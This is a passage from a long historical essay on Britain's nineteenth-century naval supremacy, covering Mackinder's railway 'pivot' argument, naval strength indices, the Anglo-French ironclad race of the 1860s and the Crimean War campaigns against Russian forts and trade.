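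Blagden also complained that the study left out states' own military build-ups. Scholars of international relations call these internal balancing and call alliances against a stronger state external balancing. Levy and Thompson counted only alliances, which suited their question about the absence of a coalition against the United States but suits the British case less well. Around 1860 France had no alliance against Britain, so a count of coalitions would miss the ironclad race then under way.

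Oh (2024), in *An Interactive Theory of Power Projection*, makes the same objection and adds that naval challengers have kept arming even when they could find no allies. He also disputes the picture of peaceful trading states, since European sea powers regularly used gunboats to open markets elsewhere. The Opium War gave China good reason to disagree with Angell about "marinism". This does not refute Levy and Thompson's argument, which mostly concerns relations between great powers, but it does mean that Britain's reputation for being harmless, where it had one, was mainly limited to Europe.

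Oh's own explanation also includes distraction, but in a different form. He argues that a naval race begins or ends according to how much money and material each side can extract from its society, while its outcome depends partly on whether the two rivals have common enemies and available allies. In his study of Britain and France from 1856 to 1870, such alignment was possible. A third power could therefore both draw French money into the army and give France a reason to settle its quarrels with Britain.

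Cost may have kept some states out of the naval competition regardless of the threats they feared. *Sea Power*, an economic study of more than two dozen navies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, uses a formal model in which naval warfare is capital-intensive and has high fixed costs. A state has to pay for dockyards, for example, before its first battleship is much use, and a large navy can spread that expense over many ships. The model accounts for why naval power is more concentrated than land power and why arms competition intensifies periodically. This may help explain why most countries never tried to match Britain, but it explains less about France, which already had the dockyards.

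### How to tell the explanations apart

In a quiet year, distraction, lack of fear and deterrence would each lead France to build few ships and leave Britain alone. Historians can tell them apart only by looking at times when one condition changed and the others stayed roughly the same.

If distraction was the cause, French naval spending should have risen when the danger on land receded and fallen when it returned. Checking this requires comparing the army and navy budgets year by year, excluding the cost of colonial expeditions, since an invasion of Mexico could raise naval spending without adding any ships to fight Britain. The comparison also has to allow for delay, because a battleship ordered in a calm year might enter service during a crisis, and counting ships alone would then give the wrong answer.

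Ministers' reasons matter as much as the spending totals. If a French navy minister accepted a cut because the army needed the money, but still asked for a fleet to match Britain's, that would support Kennedy. If he had money to spare but saw no British threat worth arming against, that would support Levy and Thompson.

The best evidence of deterrence would be a French plan dropped for fear of the Royal Navy. French responses to changes in British strength would also help, especially if the causes of those changes had nothing to do with France. If the French grew bolder whenever a colonial war drew British ships away, and more careful when the ships came back, the fleet was probably restraining them.

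Without evidence of this kind, historians can fit each explanation to almost any fact. Fuller accuses the naval historian John Beeler of circular reasoning for treating the absence of war between 1860 and 1880 as proof that other powers acknowledged British dominance. Kennedy's supporters could make a similar mistake by calling France distracted whenever it built little and ambitious whenever it built a lot. The most useful records would come from years when France was secure on land, had money to spend and still chose not to compete at sea.

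## The case that railways were ending the advantage of sea power

Troubles on land are temporary, so they cannot explain why Britain's position at sea weakened permanently. Paul Kennedy also argued, in his 1974 essay "Mahan versus Mackinder", that railways and the spread of industry were making sea power itself less valuable. He took much of the argument from a lecture Halford Mackinder gave in London in January 1904.

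### Mackinder's "pivot"

The Oxford geographer Halford Mackinder (1904) proposed in his lecture *The Geographical Pivot of History* that four centuries of European expansion by sea had just ended. His subject was mobility, meaning how far and how freely a people could move its forces. For about a thousand years, horsemen from the Asian steppe had ridden into Europe through the gap between the Ural mountains and the Caspian Sea. After Portuguese sailors found the way round the Cape of Good Hope, Europeans could reach the coasts of India and China by ship and press on the steppe peoples from behind.

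Mackinder did not compare the cost of ships and horses, but ships were much cheaper. A camel carried less than a quarter of a ton and had to eat on the way, while a sailing ship carried hundreds of tons with a small crew and used the wind for free.

Railways at first helped shipping, because they mostly carried goods to and from ports. Mackinder thought that lines across whole continents would have the opposite effect, above all on the steppe, where builders had too little timber and stone to make good roads. There the train replaced the horse and camel directly. It also saved labour. Workers usually had to handle seaborne goods four times, at the factory, the two wharves and the inland warehouse, but a railway truck could run from factory to warehouse with only two handlings. If *h* is the cost of one handling, goods arriving by sea lose their advantage at the distance inland where

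4*h* + sea freight + rail freight from the coast = 2*h* + rail freight across the continent.

Farther inland, the railway is cheaper.

Mackinder's "pivot area" was the part of Europe and Asia that ships could not enter. It covered about 9 million of the landmass's 21 million square miles, most of them Russian. An enemy fleet could not use its great rivers, since the Volga, Oxus and Jaxartes empty into inland salt waters and the Ob, Yenisei and Lena into the frozen Arctic. He drew an inner crescent around it of states with both land frontiers and coasts, such as Germany, Turkey, India and China. Britain, Japan and the United States belonged to an outer crescent beyond the reach of Russian armies.

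Mackinder feared that the pivot state would conquer the lands around it, or ally with Germany, and use a continent's resources to build a fleet, so that "the empire of the world would then be in sight". He wanted the sea powers to support armies in France, Italy, Egypt, India and Korea, which would force the enemy to keep spending on soldiers. Mackinder was asking Britain to create the kind of distraction that, in Kennedy's account, its rivals had brought on themselves.

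Mackinder (1919), in *Democratic Ideals and Reality*, renamed the area the Heartland and extended it to the basins of the Baltic and the Black Sea, because the First World War had shown that a land power could close those seas to enemy fleets. Reid (2022), in *Mahan and Mackinder*, writes that the new version put more stress on eastern Europe. Mackinder now held that whoever ruled eastern Europe would command the Heartland, then the joined continents of Europe, Asia and Africa, and finally the world. This version relied on mines and coastal guns as well as trains, so the 1904 lecture is the better test of what railways alone could do.

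### Amery's objection and Kennedy's use of it

Leo Amery, a young journalist and later a Conservative minister, told the meeting that Mackinder had underrated ships. He said the sea was better for moving troops than anything "except fifteen or twenty parallel lines of railway". He also expected aircraft to join ships and trains eventually. He thought the countries with the most industry and the best science would then win, whether they lay on an island or in the middle of a continent.

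Mackinder replied that no navy could move the largest armies, and recalled that the Germans had marched nearly a million men into France. But he agreed that sea power rested on industrial wealth, and he worried that Russia would acquire enough wealth to build a great fleet.

Spencer Wilkinson, a writer on military affairs, disputed the historical evidence instead. The steppe horsemen had mostly conquered states that were divided or already in decay, so he thought their success was a poor guide to the future. He believed that an island with a strong navy could still hold the balance between divided continental powers, and that Japan, Britain's ally since 1902, would soon do in East Asia what Britain had done in Europe.

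Kennedy largely agreed with Amery. In *The New York Review of Books* in 2004, he called Amery's comment "perhaps the most acute" of the responses. He had already quoted it in *The Rise and Fall of British Naval Mastery*, adding his own emphasis, according to Airminded's *It's That Man Again* (2005).

The "Mahan" of Kennedy's title is Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval officer who attributed Britain's rise to its command of the sea. Kennedy found Mahan a good guide to the age of sail but thought Mackinder was a better guide to the period that followed. Railways let large countries exploit their interiors and build up industry, which could then pay for fleets. They also let a blockaded country bring in some supplies by land. Reid objects that later writers have exaggerated the contrast, since the two men shared much of their view of the world. Mackinder's lecture cites Mahan on the strategic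 importance of a single continuous ocean.

Kennedy's argument is strongest where it relies least on Mackinder's pivot. In a 1902 book, Mackinder had warned of "vast Powers, broad-based on the resources of half continents". *Mackinder's World* (American Diplomacy, 2000) explains that he meant Russia and the United States. Railways helped make the United States the world's largest industrial economy even though it was open to the sea on both coasts, so Britain could lose its lead to a country that its ships could easily reach.

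### Panjdeh and the railway towards India

Almost twenty years before the lecture, Britain discovered how hard Russia was to reach. On 30 March 1885 Russian troops attacked an Afghan force at Panjdeh, an oasis on Afghanistan's disputed northern border, and killed several hundred men. British ministers regarded Afghanistan as a buffer protecting India. Gladstone's government called out reserves and asked Parliament for £11 million, some of it for a war in the Sudan.

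Britain struggled to find somewhere its navy could hurt Russia. Panjdeh was about 700 miles from the nearest ocean. The Black Sea, with its grain ports, was the obvious target, but British ships could reach it only through the Ottoman straits. The sultan would not open them, and Germany and Austria-Hungary were among the powers that urged him to keep them shut. That left the Baltic, which is icebound for part of the year, and the Pacific. The navy assembled a squadron for the Baltic and occupied Port Hamilton, a group of islands off Korea, as a base for attacking Vladivostok. But Vladivostok was more than 3,500 miles from Panjdeh, and its loss would not have stopped Russian troops on the Afghan border.

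Britain and Russia settled the quarrel by negotiation. Russia kept Panjdeh and the Afghans kept the Zulfikar Pass, farther west. British threats may have discouraged Russia from going on to Herat, the main city of western Afghanistan, if it ever intended to. But Britain had also prepared troops in India, so any deterrent effect was not due to the fleet alone.

Distance and the closed straits were enough to protect Russia in March 1885, and railways had little to do with it. Russia had begun a line eastwards from the Caspian in 1880, but it still ended some 400 miles short of Panjdeh. The line later made a larger war possible. It reached Merv in 1886 and Samarkand in 1888, and by the end of 1898 a branch ran to Kushk on the Afghan border. Troops from European Russia still had to cross the Caspian by steamer, but no British warship could get there to stop them. In 1906 Russia opened a line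 from Orenburg to Tashkent that avoided the crossing.

In the early 1900s, British military planners commonly estimated that Russia could send 150,000 to 200,000 men against Afghanistan. Lord Kitchener, who commanded the army in India, wanted more than 100,000 reinforcements from Britain in such a war, and they would have had to travel by sea. In his essay *The Influence and Application of Sea Power on Expeditions Based on India*, the artillery officer MacMunn (1904) treated British command of the sea as the foundation of any campaign from India, including one through the mountain passes. But Britain's small regular army limited how many soldiers its ships could deliver.

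These estimates need some caution because they helped the army argue for more men. Kennedy notes that the army's supporters welcomed Mackinder's lecture as further reason to worry about India. The estimates also depended on transport beyond the end of the track. Some 500 miles of Afghanistan, without any railway, separated Kushk from the British railhead at Chaman. A Russian army would have had to cross them with pack animals, which Mackinder expected trains to replace. Arthur Balfour, the Prime Minister, told the Commons in May 1905 that a surprise invasion of India was impossible, but that Britain should treat any attempt to extend Russia's strategic railways into Afghanistan as an act of aggression. He evidently considered the railway a serious danger, but one that Britain could see coming years ahead.

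### The trial in Manchuria

Mackinder had cited the Russian army in Manchuria as proof of what a railway could do. Within a fortnight, Japan attacked the Russian naval base at Port Arthur, as the geographer Robin Butlin notes. According to Far Outliers' *Trans-Siberian Railway to 1916* (2016), Japan chose to strike before Russia could close the last gap in the Trans-Siberian line, at Lake Baikal. Trains relied on a ferry there until Russia finished the track round the southern shore later in 1904. That stretch has 33 tunnels and more than a hundred bridges and viaducts, according to History Today's *The Trans-Siberian Railway*. The lake was frozen in the first weeks of the war, so soldiers marched across the ice and horses pulled railway wagons along rails laid on it.

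When the Russo-Japanese War began, the weakest sections of the Trans-Siberian Railway could pass only three or four military trains a day in each direction, so an army corps of about 30,000 men, with its guns and horses, took about a month to arrive. By the end of the war the railway was passing about a dozen a day. Russia began with about 100,000 soldiers in the Far East and, despite heavy losses, had about 300,000 at the battle of Mukden early in 1905.

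Mackinder had compared this effort with that of the British army in South Africa, which had travelled a similar distance by sea to fight the Boers. Britain shipped about 30,000 men a month there in the busiest part of the winter of 1899–1900. One poor railway came close to matching a great sea power within its first year of war, which makes Amery's figure of fifteen or twenty lines look like an exaggeration. The comparison makes the railway look a little better than it was, because Britain was shorter of trained soldiers than of ships, and the ships could go anywhere afterwards.

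Russia still lost the war. Japan's armies had only a short sea crossing, so they arrived before most of the Russian reinforcements, and the Japanese navy protected their supplies. In May 1905 the navy destroyed the fleet Russia had sent from the Baltic. Under the peace treaty Russia gave up Port Arthur and the railway that led to it from the north. Wilkinson's forecast about Japan had come true in less than two years.

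A defender of Mackinder could answer that the railway was late rather than useless. In the summer of 1905 the Russian army was still growing, Japan was running short of men and money, and revolution at home had given the tsar a strong reason to stop fighting. Even so, Britain could take some comfort from the war, because Japan won in a coastal region, where ships could land and supply an army. But Japan had a large conscript army to land and Britain did not, so the victory is weaker evidence of what the Royal Navy could have achieved alone.

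### Cheap ships and a forecast

For trade, the railway was far from replacing the ship. Scientific American's *The Trans-Siberian Railroad*, published in August 1899, put the steamer rate from Bremen to Shanghai at under $6 a ton and the cost of sending the cheapest goods by rail at over $200. The rail figure is too high, since the lowest tariff in the article works out at about $53 for 7,000 miles. Even at $53, rail cost roughly nine times as much as the steamer. In Mackinder's equation, the two extra handlings of sea freight would have had to cost some $47 a ton to make up the difference. Rail was no faster either. At 150 miles a day, a good speed for freight on a crowded single track by the magazine's estimate, the journey would take about 47 days, against 46 by steamer.

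Mackinder had partly allowed for this. He called sea traffic "relatively cheap" and expected ships to keep the trade of coastal regions. Freight rates are evidence against the idea that railways were already taking long-distance trade from British ships, but they do not settle the military question, because a government at war will pay a great deal for shells and food that it cannot get by sea.

His lecture was mainly about the future. He admitted that the Trans-Siberian was "a single and precarious line" and that Russia was not yet a match for the states around it, but predicted that railways would cover all Asia before the century was old. Progress was slower. 1914-1918-online's *Conditions of the Russian Railroads before the First World War* describes a network that was densest in the western provinces, inadequate for so large a country and lightly used. Russia did not complete a route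 to the Pacific entirely on its own territory until 1916.

Reid observes that in 1904 there were few historical examples to support Mackinder's theory. There were even fewer from the Victorian decades. Mackinder himself said that a generation earlier steam and the Suez Canal had seemed to favour sea power over land power, and that railways had then mainly carried cargo to the ships.

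## How large the lead was: measuring the fleets and the French ironclad challenge

In *Seapower in Global Politics* (1988), the political scientist George Modelski and William Thompson, Levy's co-author, estimated each great power's share of the world's naval capability in every year since 1494. By their estimates, Britain and France were almost level in 1862, at the height of a race to build ironclads.

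### Turning ships into shares

Rasler and Thompson, in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, explain the method. A ship counts only if it was fit for the front line of a fleet. From 1757 to 1860 that meant a ship of the line with at least 60 guns, and from 1861 a first-class battleship. From 1816 the index gives naval spending the same weight as ships, to smooth out sudden changes in technology. A country's share is therefore

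½ × (its ships ÷ all the powers' ships) + ½ × (its spending ÷ all the powers' spending).

For the 1850s and 1860s, "all the powers" means Britain, France, Russia and the United States. In the results Oh reprints, Britain had a share of 50.5 percent in 1856 and France had 26.9 percent. In 1862 their shares were almost equal, at 40.1 and 39.8 percent, but by 1868 Britain had 51.4 percent and France 27.6 percent.

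Britain fell short of the Admiralty's yardstick, the next two navies combined, in 1862, when its 0.401 was about 73 per cent of the French and American total of 0.548 (0.398 + 0.150). It exceeded the yardstick in 1868, when its 0.514 was about 126 per cent of the French and Russian total of 0.408 (0.276 + 0.132).

The 1862 result exaggerates the danger, because the United States was building up its navy to fight the Confederacy and was an unlikely partner for France. Britain had 90 per cent of the combined strength of France and Russia. Because the shares add up to one, American growth also lowered Britain's share even if the British fleet stayed the same. Britain's share was 0.401 again in 1865, although France's had fallen to 0.273.

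The change of definition in 1861 is a bigger problem. Britain's share rose from 0.493 in 1860 to 0.574 in 1861, then fell by 30 per cent in a year, though the fleet had suffered no disaster. Wooden ships of the line no longer counted, so half of the index now depended on a handful of ironclads. If the powers have ten ironclads and Britain owns four of them, one more British ship adds nearly three percentage points to its share, compared with about a quarter of a point when the powers had a hundred ships of the line.

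In *Fighting the forces of gravity*, a study of navies and trade, Rahman (2010) warns that the experiments of 1859 to 1890 make ship counts hard to compare between navies. Rahman found that countries traded less when they were in conflict with a power that had many ships of the line or, later, many dreadnoughts. He found no such effect for battleship counts from 1861 to 1879, perhaps because the counts are a poor guide to what those ships could do.

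Crisher and Souva (2014), in *Power at Sea*, instead measure all the world's navies by tonnage, from 1865 to 2011. For the early years they count every warship of at least 1,000 tons, which includes cruisers as well as battleships. They caution that tonnage cannot show how well a navy would fight. Their series also starts too late to cover the worst years of the French challenge.

Both datasets continue past 1914, but neither counts ships by the same rules throughout. Crisher and Souva raise their minimum ship size in 1880 and change their rules again in 1906, while Modelski and Thompson separate dreadnoughts from older battleships after 1910. A graph of Britain's share across the whole century therefore compares different kinds of ship at its start and end.

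### From the 1858 committee to the *Warrior*

In December 1858 a committee of Treasury and Admiralty officials compared the British and French fleets. Each had 29 complete steam ships of the line. Britain had another 21 under construction, under conversion or waiting for engines, and France had 11, so Britain could expect to lead by 50 to 40. But France had more complete steam frigates, 34 to 26, and was building four ironclads while Britain was building none.

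The French had caught up mainly by putting engines into their sailing ships, which was quicker than building new ones. Britain still had 296 sailing vessels to France's 144, but many of these were small, and none could manoeuvre against a steamer in a calm, so a total count of warships would have overstated Britain's lead.

That August, Queen Victoria had complained that for the first time Britain had fewer ships at sea than France, and that France could keep its fleet together in Europe. Fear of invasion made such comparisons politically powerful. The committee thought that by 1860 the French steam fleet could carry an army of 60,000 men.

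Breemer describes what the Admiralty knew about the first French ironclad. Lieutenant Colonel Claremont, the British military attaché in Paris, saw the ship under construction at Toulon and watched gunnery trials against iron plates. At twenty metres, hollow shot turned to dust and solid iron shot shattered. Cast-steel shot split the plates but did not pierce them. Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for British warship design, still doubted that such heavy ships would be stable in rough seas, and he expected better guns to defeat the armour.

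The ship at Toulon was the *Gloire*. France ordered it in March 1858 and had it in service by August 1860. Its wooden hull was armoured all along the waterline and gun deck. Britain ordered the *Warrior* in May 1859 and completed it in October 1861, so France had a seagoing ironclad in service fourteen months before Britain did.

The *Warrior*'s iron hull allowed it to be larger and faster. Walker wanted it to be fast enough to choose the range at which it fought. But its armour did not cover the bow and stern, and Palmerston at first thought this made it inferior to the *Gloire*. Fuller also doubts that it was much better, since the *Gloire* was only a knot or two slower, but Andrew Lambert believes it comprehensively outclassed the French ships. The *Warrior* and the *Gloire* never fought, so the comparison rests on their designs and on trials of guns and plates.

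### Near parity and recovery, 1862 to 1868

After France ordered ten more ironclads in November 1860, British ministers began to make alarming forecasts. In July 1861 Palmerston predicted that France would have 17 ironclads the following summer and Britain 15 or 16. But by the end of 1862 France had six in service and Britain four. Gladstone, who thought the French would need at least four years to get ready, was much closer, as the first of the ten new ships entered service in February 1865.

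The table shows Modelski and Thompson's shares, as Oh gives them, alongside the number of seagoing ironclads in service at the end of each year. The ship numbers are based on the completion dates Andrew Lambert lists and exclude coast defence ships and small armoured cruisers.

| Year | British share | French share | British ironclads | French ironclads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 0.493 | 0.323 | 0 | 1 |
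| 1861 | 0.574 | 0.304 | 1 | 1 |
| 1862 | 0.401 | 0.398 | 4 | 6 |
| 1863 | 0.449 | 0.315 | 5 | 6 |
| 1864 | 0.490 | 0.269 | 8 | 6 |
| 1865 | 0.401 | 0.273 | 9 | 11 |
| 1866 | 0.475 | 0.278 | 13 | 12 |
| 1867 | 0.493 | 0.299 | 16 | 16 |
| 1868 | 0.514 | 0.276 | 20 | 16 |

Oh dates the British recovery from 1863, and money was one cause. French naval spending fell from 219 million francs in 1862 to 138 million in 1863, while British spending fell only from £11.4 million to £10.8 million. Napoleon III had given the French legislature some control over military and naval spending in December 1861, and by 1863 his shipbuilding programme was behind schedule. Britain had private iron shipyards as well as more money, and in September 1861 it ordered three enormous iron-hulled ships of the *Minotaur* class.

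Andrew Lambert reports that Britain also led in armour and guns. Its plate was at least 25 per cent stronger than French plate, and its new six-ton gun could pierce any French armour. The French were still using old muzzle-loaders with rifling added, which by the end of 1863 were clearly inadequate against ironclads. Replacing them would have taken years and a great deal of money. He thinks this helped persuade Napoleon III to end the race.

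Andrew Lambert concludes that Britain had recovered undisputed superiority by 1864, thanks to five converted wooden battleships and four large iron frigates. That seems early by his own dates, since only three of those nine ships were complete by the end of 1864, and a year later France again had more ironclads in service. Britain did not have a clear lead in numbers until 1868.

But slow completion partly reflected confidence. The *Agincourt*, one of the *Minotaur* class, left its building dock in March 1865 but was not ready for sea until December 1868, because the French challenge had collapsed and the work was no longer urgent. British superiority in 1864 is easier to defend by pointing to better guns, stronger armour and ships still being completed than by counting ships ready to fight.

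Official counts often did not separate finished ships from unfinished ones. Admiral Robinson counted 19 British ironclads and 16 French in August 1866. He must have included unfinished ships, since four of the French ships entered service only in 1867.

### Ships on the list and ships ready for war

Two returns to Parliament in 1862 show how large the navy looked on paper. According to Fuller, the February return listed 57 screw-driven ships of the line, 44 screw frigates, 197 gunboats and seven armoured floating batteries left over from the Crimean War. It also listed four ironclad frigates as built and eleven as under construction. The June return still listed four as complete: the *Warrior*, the *Black Prince*, the *Defence* and the *Resistance*.

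According to Andrew Lambert's dates, only the *Warrior* and the *Defence* were complete that June. The *Black Prince* followed in September and the *Resistance* in October. All four had been afloat since the spring of 1861, so the returns probably counted launched ships as finished. From mid-May until September, France had five or six ironclads in service to Britain's two.

The older ships also needed work. Most of the fleet was in reserve, and Fuller writes that refitting and manning those ships in an emergency took months. Four of the seven floating batteries never entered commission. The *Terror* was the only one to serve abroad. It was stationed at Bermuda, where marine growth covered its hull and the navy struggled to find enough men for its guns.

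Crews were a problem even for sound ships. In 1862 the navy employed 75,000 men and had 15,000 reserves, but Somerset, the First Lord, told Gladstone that the reserves were not available for general service. Ministers believed that France could mobilise 25,000 seamen within a month and used this to justify keeping so many British sailors on active duty. The ships in reserve could therefore deter an enemy only if it expected Britain to have time to man them.

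Many of the men on active duty were far from France, on ships that could not have helped in a battle in the Channel. China and North America could each require up to 10,000 men in a year of war or crisis. Wooden ships did most of this work, partly because iron hulls fouled quickly and needed frequent docking. As late as April 1864 an Admiralty spokesman told the Commons that the government needed a vast number of wooden ships as "the police of the sea".

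These duties also distort the spending half of Modelski and Thompson's index. Andrew Lambert puts the cost of Britain's new ironclads at about £1 million a year, out of naval estimates that averaged £11.1 million between 1859 and 1865. He attributes the high total mainly to the cost of manning large active forces. A pound spent on sailors in China counts towards Britain's share as much as a pound spent on an ironclad at Portsmouth. France also paid for distant expeditions, but Britain had far more of the world to patrol, so the index probably overstates its strength relative to France.

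### A managed race or a lost lead?

Andrew Lambert thinks France built its fleet to put pressure on Britain, and a French threat in 1860 supports his view. The French ambassador warned that France would destroy Britain's dockyards unless Britain supported French policy on uniting the Danubian Principalities (later Romania). The French ships were cheaply built, but for this purpose they only had to look capable of fighting. Lambert thinks Palmerston never considered them a serious threat, because Britain was always going to respond to them once the Admiralty had decided how.

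Palmerston's behaviour only partly fits this. He exaggerated the danger to get money from Parliament, but in December 1860 he also argued privately that Britain had to recover its naval mastery at any price. Andrew Lambert accepts that Palmerston at times half-believed his own alarms, and that the navy's relative weakness limited what he could do about Italy in 1859. French pressure therefore had some effect before Britain caught up.

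Fuller accuses Andrew Lambert of sustaining an image of overwhelming British superiority. Fuller points to the French lead in ironclads and to the state of Britain's other ships, which were scattered, laid up or obsolete. His main concern is whether Britain could have fought the United States, but the same weaknesses would have mattered in a war with France. The two historians disagree less about the ironclad race with France than Fuller's tone suggests. Andrew Lambert writes that Britain "recovered" its superiority, and so concedes that it had been in doubt.

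The number of ironclads in service in 1862 supports Fuller most strongly. The Admiralty's naval members warned in February 1861 that French ironclads might command the Channel by the following spring, and by May 1862 France had more than twice as many ironclads as Britain. Modelski and Thompson's figure for that year also supports him, though it is based on very few ships. The shares for 1864 and 1868 support Andrew Lambert, as do shipyard capacity, spending, and the quality of guns and armour.

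These measures suit wars of different lengths. In a short war in the summer of 1862, Britain would have had to rely on two ironclads, a large wooden fleet and dockyard forts that were mostly unfinished. In a war of several years, it could have built its later ships faster than it did in peacetime. France briefly led in the newest type of warship, and Napoleon III used that lead to bargain with Britain rather than to fight.

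## Whether the navy could coerce a large land power: Russia in 1854-56 and the United States in 1861-65

A fleet strong enough to beat its rivals may still achieve little against an enemy that keeps its ships in harbour. Russia did this in the Crimean War, the only war Britain fought against another European great power between 1815 and 1914. In July 1853 Russian troops occupied the Danubian Principalities, which belonged to the Ottoman Empire. That November a Russian squadron destroyed an Ottoman one at Sinope on the Black Sea, killing about 3,000 sailors. Britain and France declared war in March 1854.

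Austria and Prussia stayed neutral, so Britain and France could reach Russia only by sea. Sir James Graham, the First Lord of the Admiralty, wanted a quick raid to destroy Sevastopol, Russia's main naval base on the Black Sea, and then a larger campaign in the Baltic. Andrew Lambert, in *The Anglo-French Crimean War Coalition, 1854–1856*, writes that Graham adapted the British plan for attacking Cherbourg. The British and French governments expected Russia to give in once it had lost Sevastopol, the fleet there and perhaps some Baltic ports.

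### Ships against forts

In the Baltic, the Russian fleet stayed behind the guns of Kronstadt, the island fortress guarding St Petersburg, and of Sveaborg, which guarded Helsinki. Rath (2011) reports in *The Global Dimensions of Britain and France’s Crimean War Naval Campaigns* that the French admiral thought taking Kronstadt would require an army as well as steam gunboats and mortar vessels that could work in shallow water. The allies had too few of these craft. Lord Ellenborough complained in Parliament that the money the government was spending on the British Museum and on rooms for learned societies would have bought 98 gunboats.

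The allies turned instead to Bomarsund, a half-finished fortress in the Åland Islands between Sweden and Finland. In June 1854 a British captain with three steamers fired on it without orders. His shot bounced off, leaving so little damage that the garrison mocked him by painting black marks on the walls to show where he had hit them. In August a French force of about 10,000 men arrived with siege guns. The attackers took two outlying towers from the land side, and the fortress surrendered on 16 August before they had breached its main walls. The allies took 2,255 prisoners and lost few men in the fighting, though cholera then broke out among the French.

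Before the allies blew up Bomarsund, the British ship *Edinburgh* tested its guns on a section of wall the engineers had left standing. Broadsides from 500 yards brought it down. Some captains took this as proof that ships could beat forts, but the French engineer Adolphe Niel replied that no ship could have fired so steadily under enemy fire.

The attack on Sevastopol that October supported Niel. The allied armies had landed in the Crimea in September, and the Russians had sunk several of their own warships across the harbour mouth to keep the allied fleets out. On 17 October more than two dozen ships of the line bombarded the harbour forts to distract the defenders from a land attack. The fleets lost about 500 men killed and wounded, several times the Russian loss in the forts, and did not silence the defences. The generals were partly to blame. Andrew Lambert writes that the French commander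 had changed the admirals' cautious plan, and that the land attack had already failed when the ships opened fire, but nobody ashore had told the admirals.

The allies did much better in 1855, when they had more of the right craft. On 9 August, 21 mortar vessels and 22 gunboats began to bombard Sveaborg from several thousand metres away, where they were very hard to hit. Over about 45 hours they burned the barracks, storehouses and dockyard. Russia later judged six battleships, two frigates and a corvette not worth repairing. Rath's figures imply about 200 Russian dead, and the Russian guns killed nobody on the allied side. But Sveaborg's stone batteries survived, and the allies had no army there to capture them. The allies stopped firing largely because the newer British mortars were splitting. A private contractor had hidden flaws in the castings with soft metal.

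On 17 October 1855, exactly a year after the failure at Sevastopol, the allies attacked Kinburn, a fort at the mouth of the Dnieper. Three French floating batteries, protected by about four inches of iron, anchored within roughly 1,000 yards of it. Russian shot dented their plates without piercing them, and their crews lost only two men killed and about two dozen wounded, mostly from fire that came through the gunports. Other warships joined the bombardment. Some 8,000 troops had landed behind the fort two days earlier and cut it off, and the garrison of about 1,500 surrendered before the day was over. Armour had allowed ships to fight a fort at close range, but Kinburn was small compared with Sevastopol or Kronstadt.

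### The siege and the supply routes

Gunboats also helped decide the siege of Sevastopol by attacking Russian supplies far from the city. In May 1855 allied troops captured Kerch, at the entrance to the Sea of Azov, and ten British gunboats entered the sea and destroyed food and fodder meant for the Russian army in the Crimea. Andrew Lambert calls this the key to the siege, because hunger and disease had badly weakened the Russians within three months.

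Russia's poor land transport made the loss of this route more serious. No railway ran to the Crimea, and Baumgart (1972), in *Der Friede von Paris 1856*, a German study of the peace, explains that a horse hauling grain that far would eat more than it could deliver. Allied soldiers reached the Crimea by sea from France and England in three weeks, while Russian soldiers took three months to march there from around Moscow. Half a century before Mackinder's lecture, the allies could supply an army on Russian soil by sea better than Russia could by land.

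The fleets still needed an army to supply, and most of that army was French. At the end of the siege, the British force in the Crimea had only about 40,000 men, a sixth of the French total. French troops stormed the Malakhov, the strongpoint on which Sevastopol's defence depended, on 8 September 1855. More than 15,000 of the defenders had been killed or had died of their wounds, and over 70,000 had been wounded. Nofi, reviewing the revised edition of Andrew Lambert's book on the war, takes its basic argument to be that Britain fought a limited war because its power was limited, which Paul Kennedy would have little reason to dispute.

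### The blockade and the Russian treasury

In *Russia's long war with the maritime powers* (Engelsberg Ideas), Andrew Lambert argues that economic pressure won the Crimean War. The blockade did little in 1854, because British merchants had already bought most of that year's Russian exports. Britain refused to recognise purchases made in 1854 for the following season, and Lambert writes that the Russian economy then collapsed within nine months, along with the government's revenue.

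Baumgart's figures support the first part of this argument better than the second. Russian exports fell by at least half between 1853 and 1854, and by about four fifths between 1853 and 1855. But some trade moved to neutral Prussia, northern industry grew in 1855 and 1856, partly because of military orders, and the harvest of 1855 was fair. State revenue in 1855 was 206 million roubles, against a pre-war average of 220 million. The deficit for 1856 was 307 million, about eleven times the pre-war average. The loss of 14 million in revenue could not account for so large a deficit, and the main cause was military spending, which the government covered by borrowing and printing money.

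The navy did add to this spending. Rath puts the Russian force guarding the Baltic coast at more than 200,000 men, about twice the number in the Crimea, and Andrew Lambert puts it at 250,000. Either figure is more than a tenth of the Russian army. But Russia would have had to guard its capital in any war with Britain and France, and it also kept troops on its western frontier in case Austria attacked.

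### The threat to Kronstadt

Andrew Lambert's *The Crimean War* (1991) argued that the British fleet's threat to St Petersburg forced Russia to accept the allied terms. At Sveaborg, small craft had burned out a naval base with little loss. Over the following winter, British yards prepared for an attack on Kronstadt with 300 gunboats and mortar vessels, about seven times the number used at Sveaborg. If Kronstadt fell, St Petersburg would be exposed. In Lambert's view, Tsar Alexander II preferred a humiliating peace to this risk and expected France to restrain British demands.

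Some Russian evidence supports this view. Rath quotes a secret report of 1854 warning that defeat on the Gulf of Finland would be worse for Russia than losing Sevastopol and the whole Crimea. After the war Captain Bartholomew Sulivan, who had planned the attack on Sveaborg, told a Russian attaché, Count Ignatyev, that fear for Kronstadt had done much to bring about the peace. According to Sulivan's own papers, Ignatyev conceded only that it might have had some influence.

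The attack might well have failed. The French navy minister thought no place in the world was more completely fortified than Kronstadt. Russia had laid mines in the approaches, though those that exploded against British ships in 1855 were too weak to hole them. Rear-Admiral Richard Dundas, who had commanded at Sveaborg, was the plan's firmest sceptic. When allied commanders met in Paris in January 1856, they concluded only that success "might be hoped for" with a flotilla clearly superior to the Russian one. But Alexander had to decide before anyone could test the plan, so the threat could have influenced him even if the attack would have failed.

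### What the tsar's advisers discussed

Austria forced the decision by sending Russia peace terms it had agreed with France, in December 1855, and threatening to break off relations if Russia refused them. The terms included a ban on warships in the Black Sea and the loss of part of Bessarabia, a province near the mouth of the Danube. They also let the allies raise further demands later.

Alexander discussed the terms with a small group of advisers on 1 January 1856. Most favoured accepting if Russia could avoid losing territory and meeting the further demands. Austria insisted on all its terms, and the group met again on 15 January. Baumgart has pieced together what the advisers said from their notes and memoranda.

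Sweden had signed a treaty with Britain and France in November, and Count Nesselrode, the chancellor, said he feared that Austria, the other German states and perhaps Denmark would join them. He believed that the allies had decided to occupy the whole Crimea and send French troops from the Danube into Bessarabia, which might draw in Austria. But Napoleon III was showing signs of friendliness, and Nesselrode thought an early peace might separate him from Britain.

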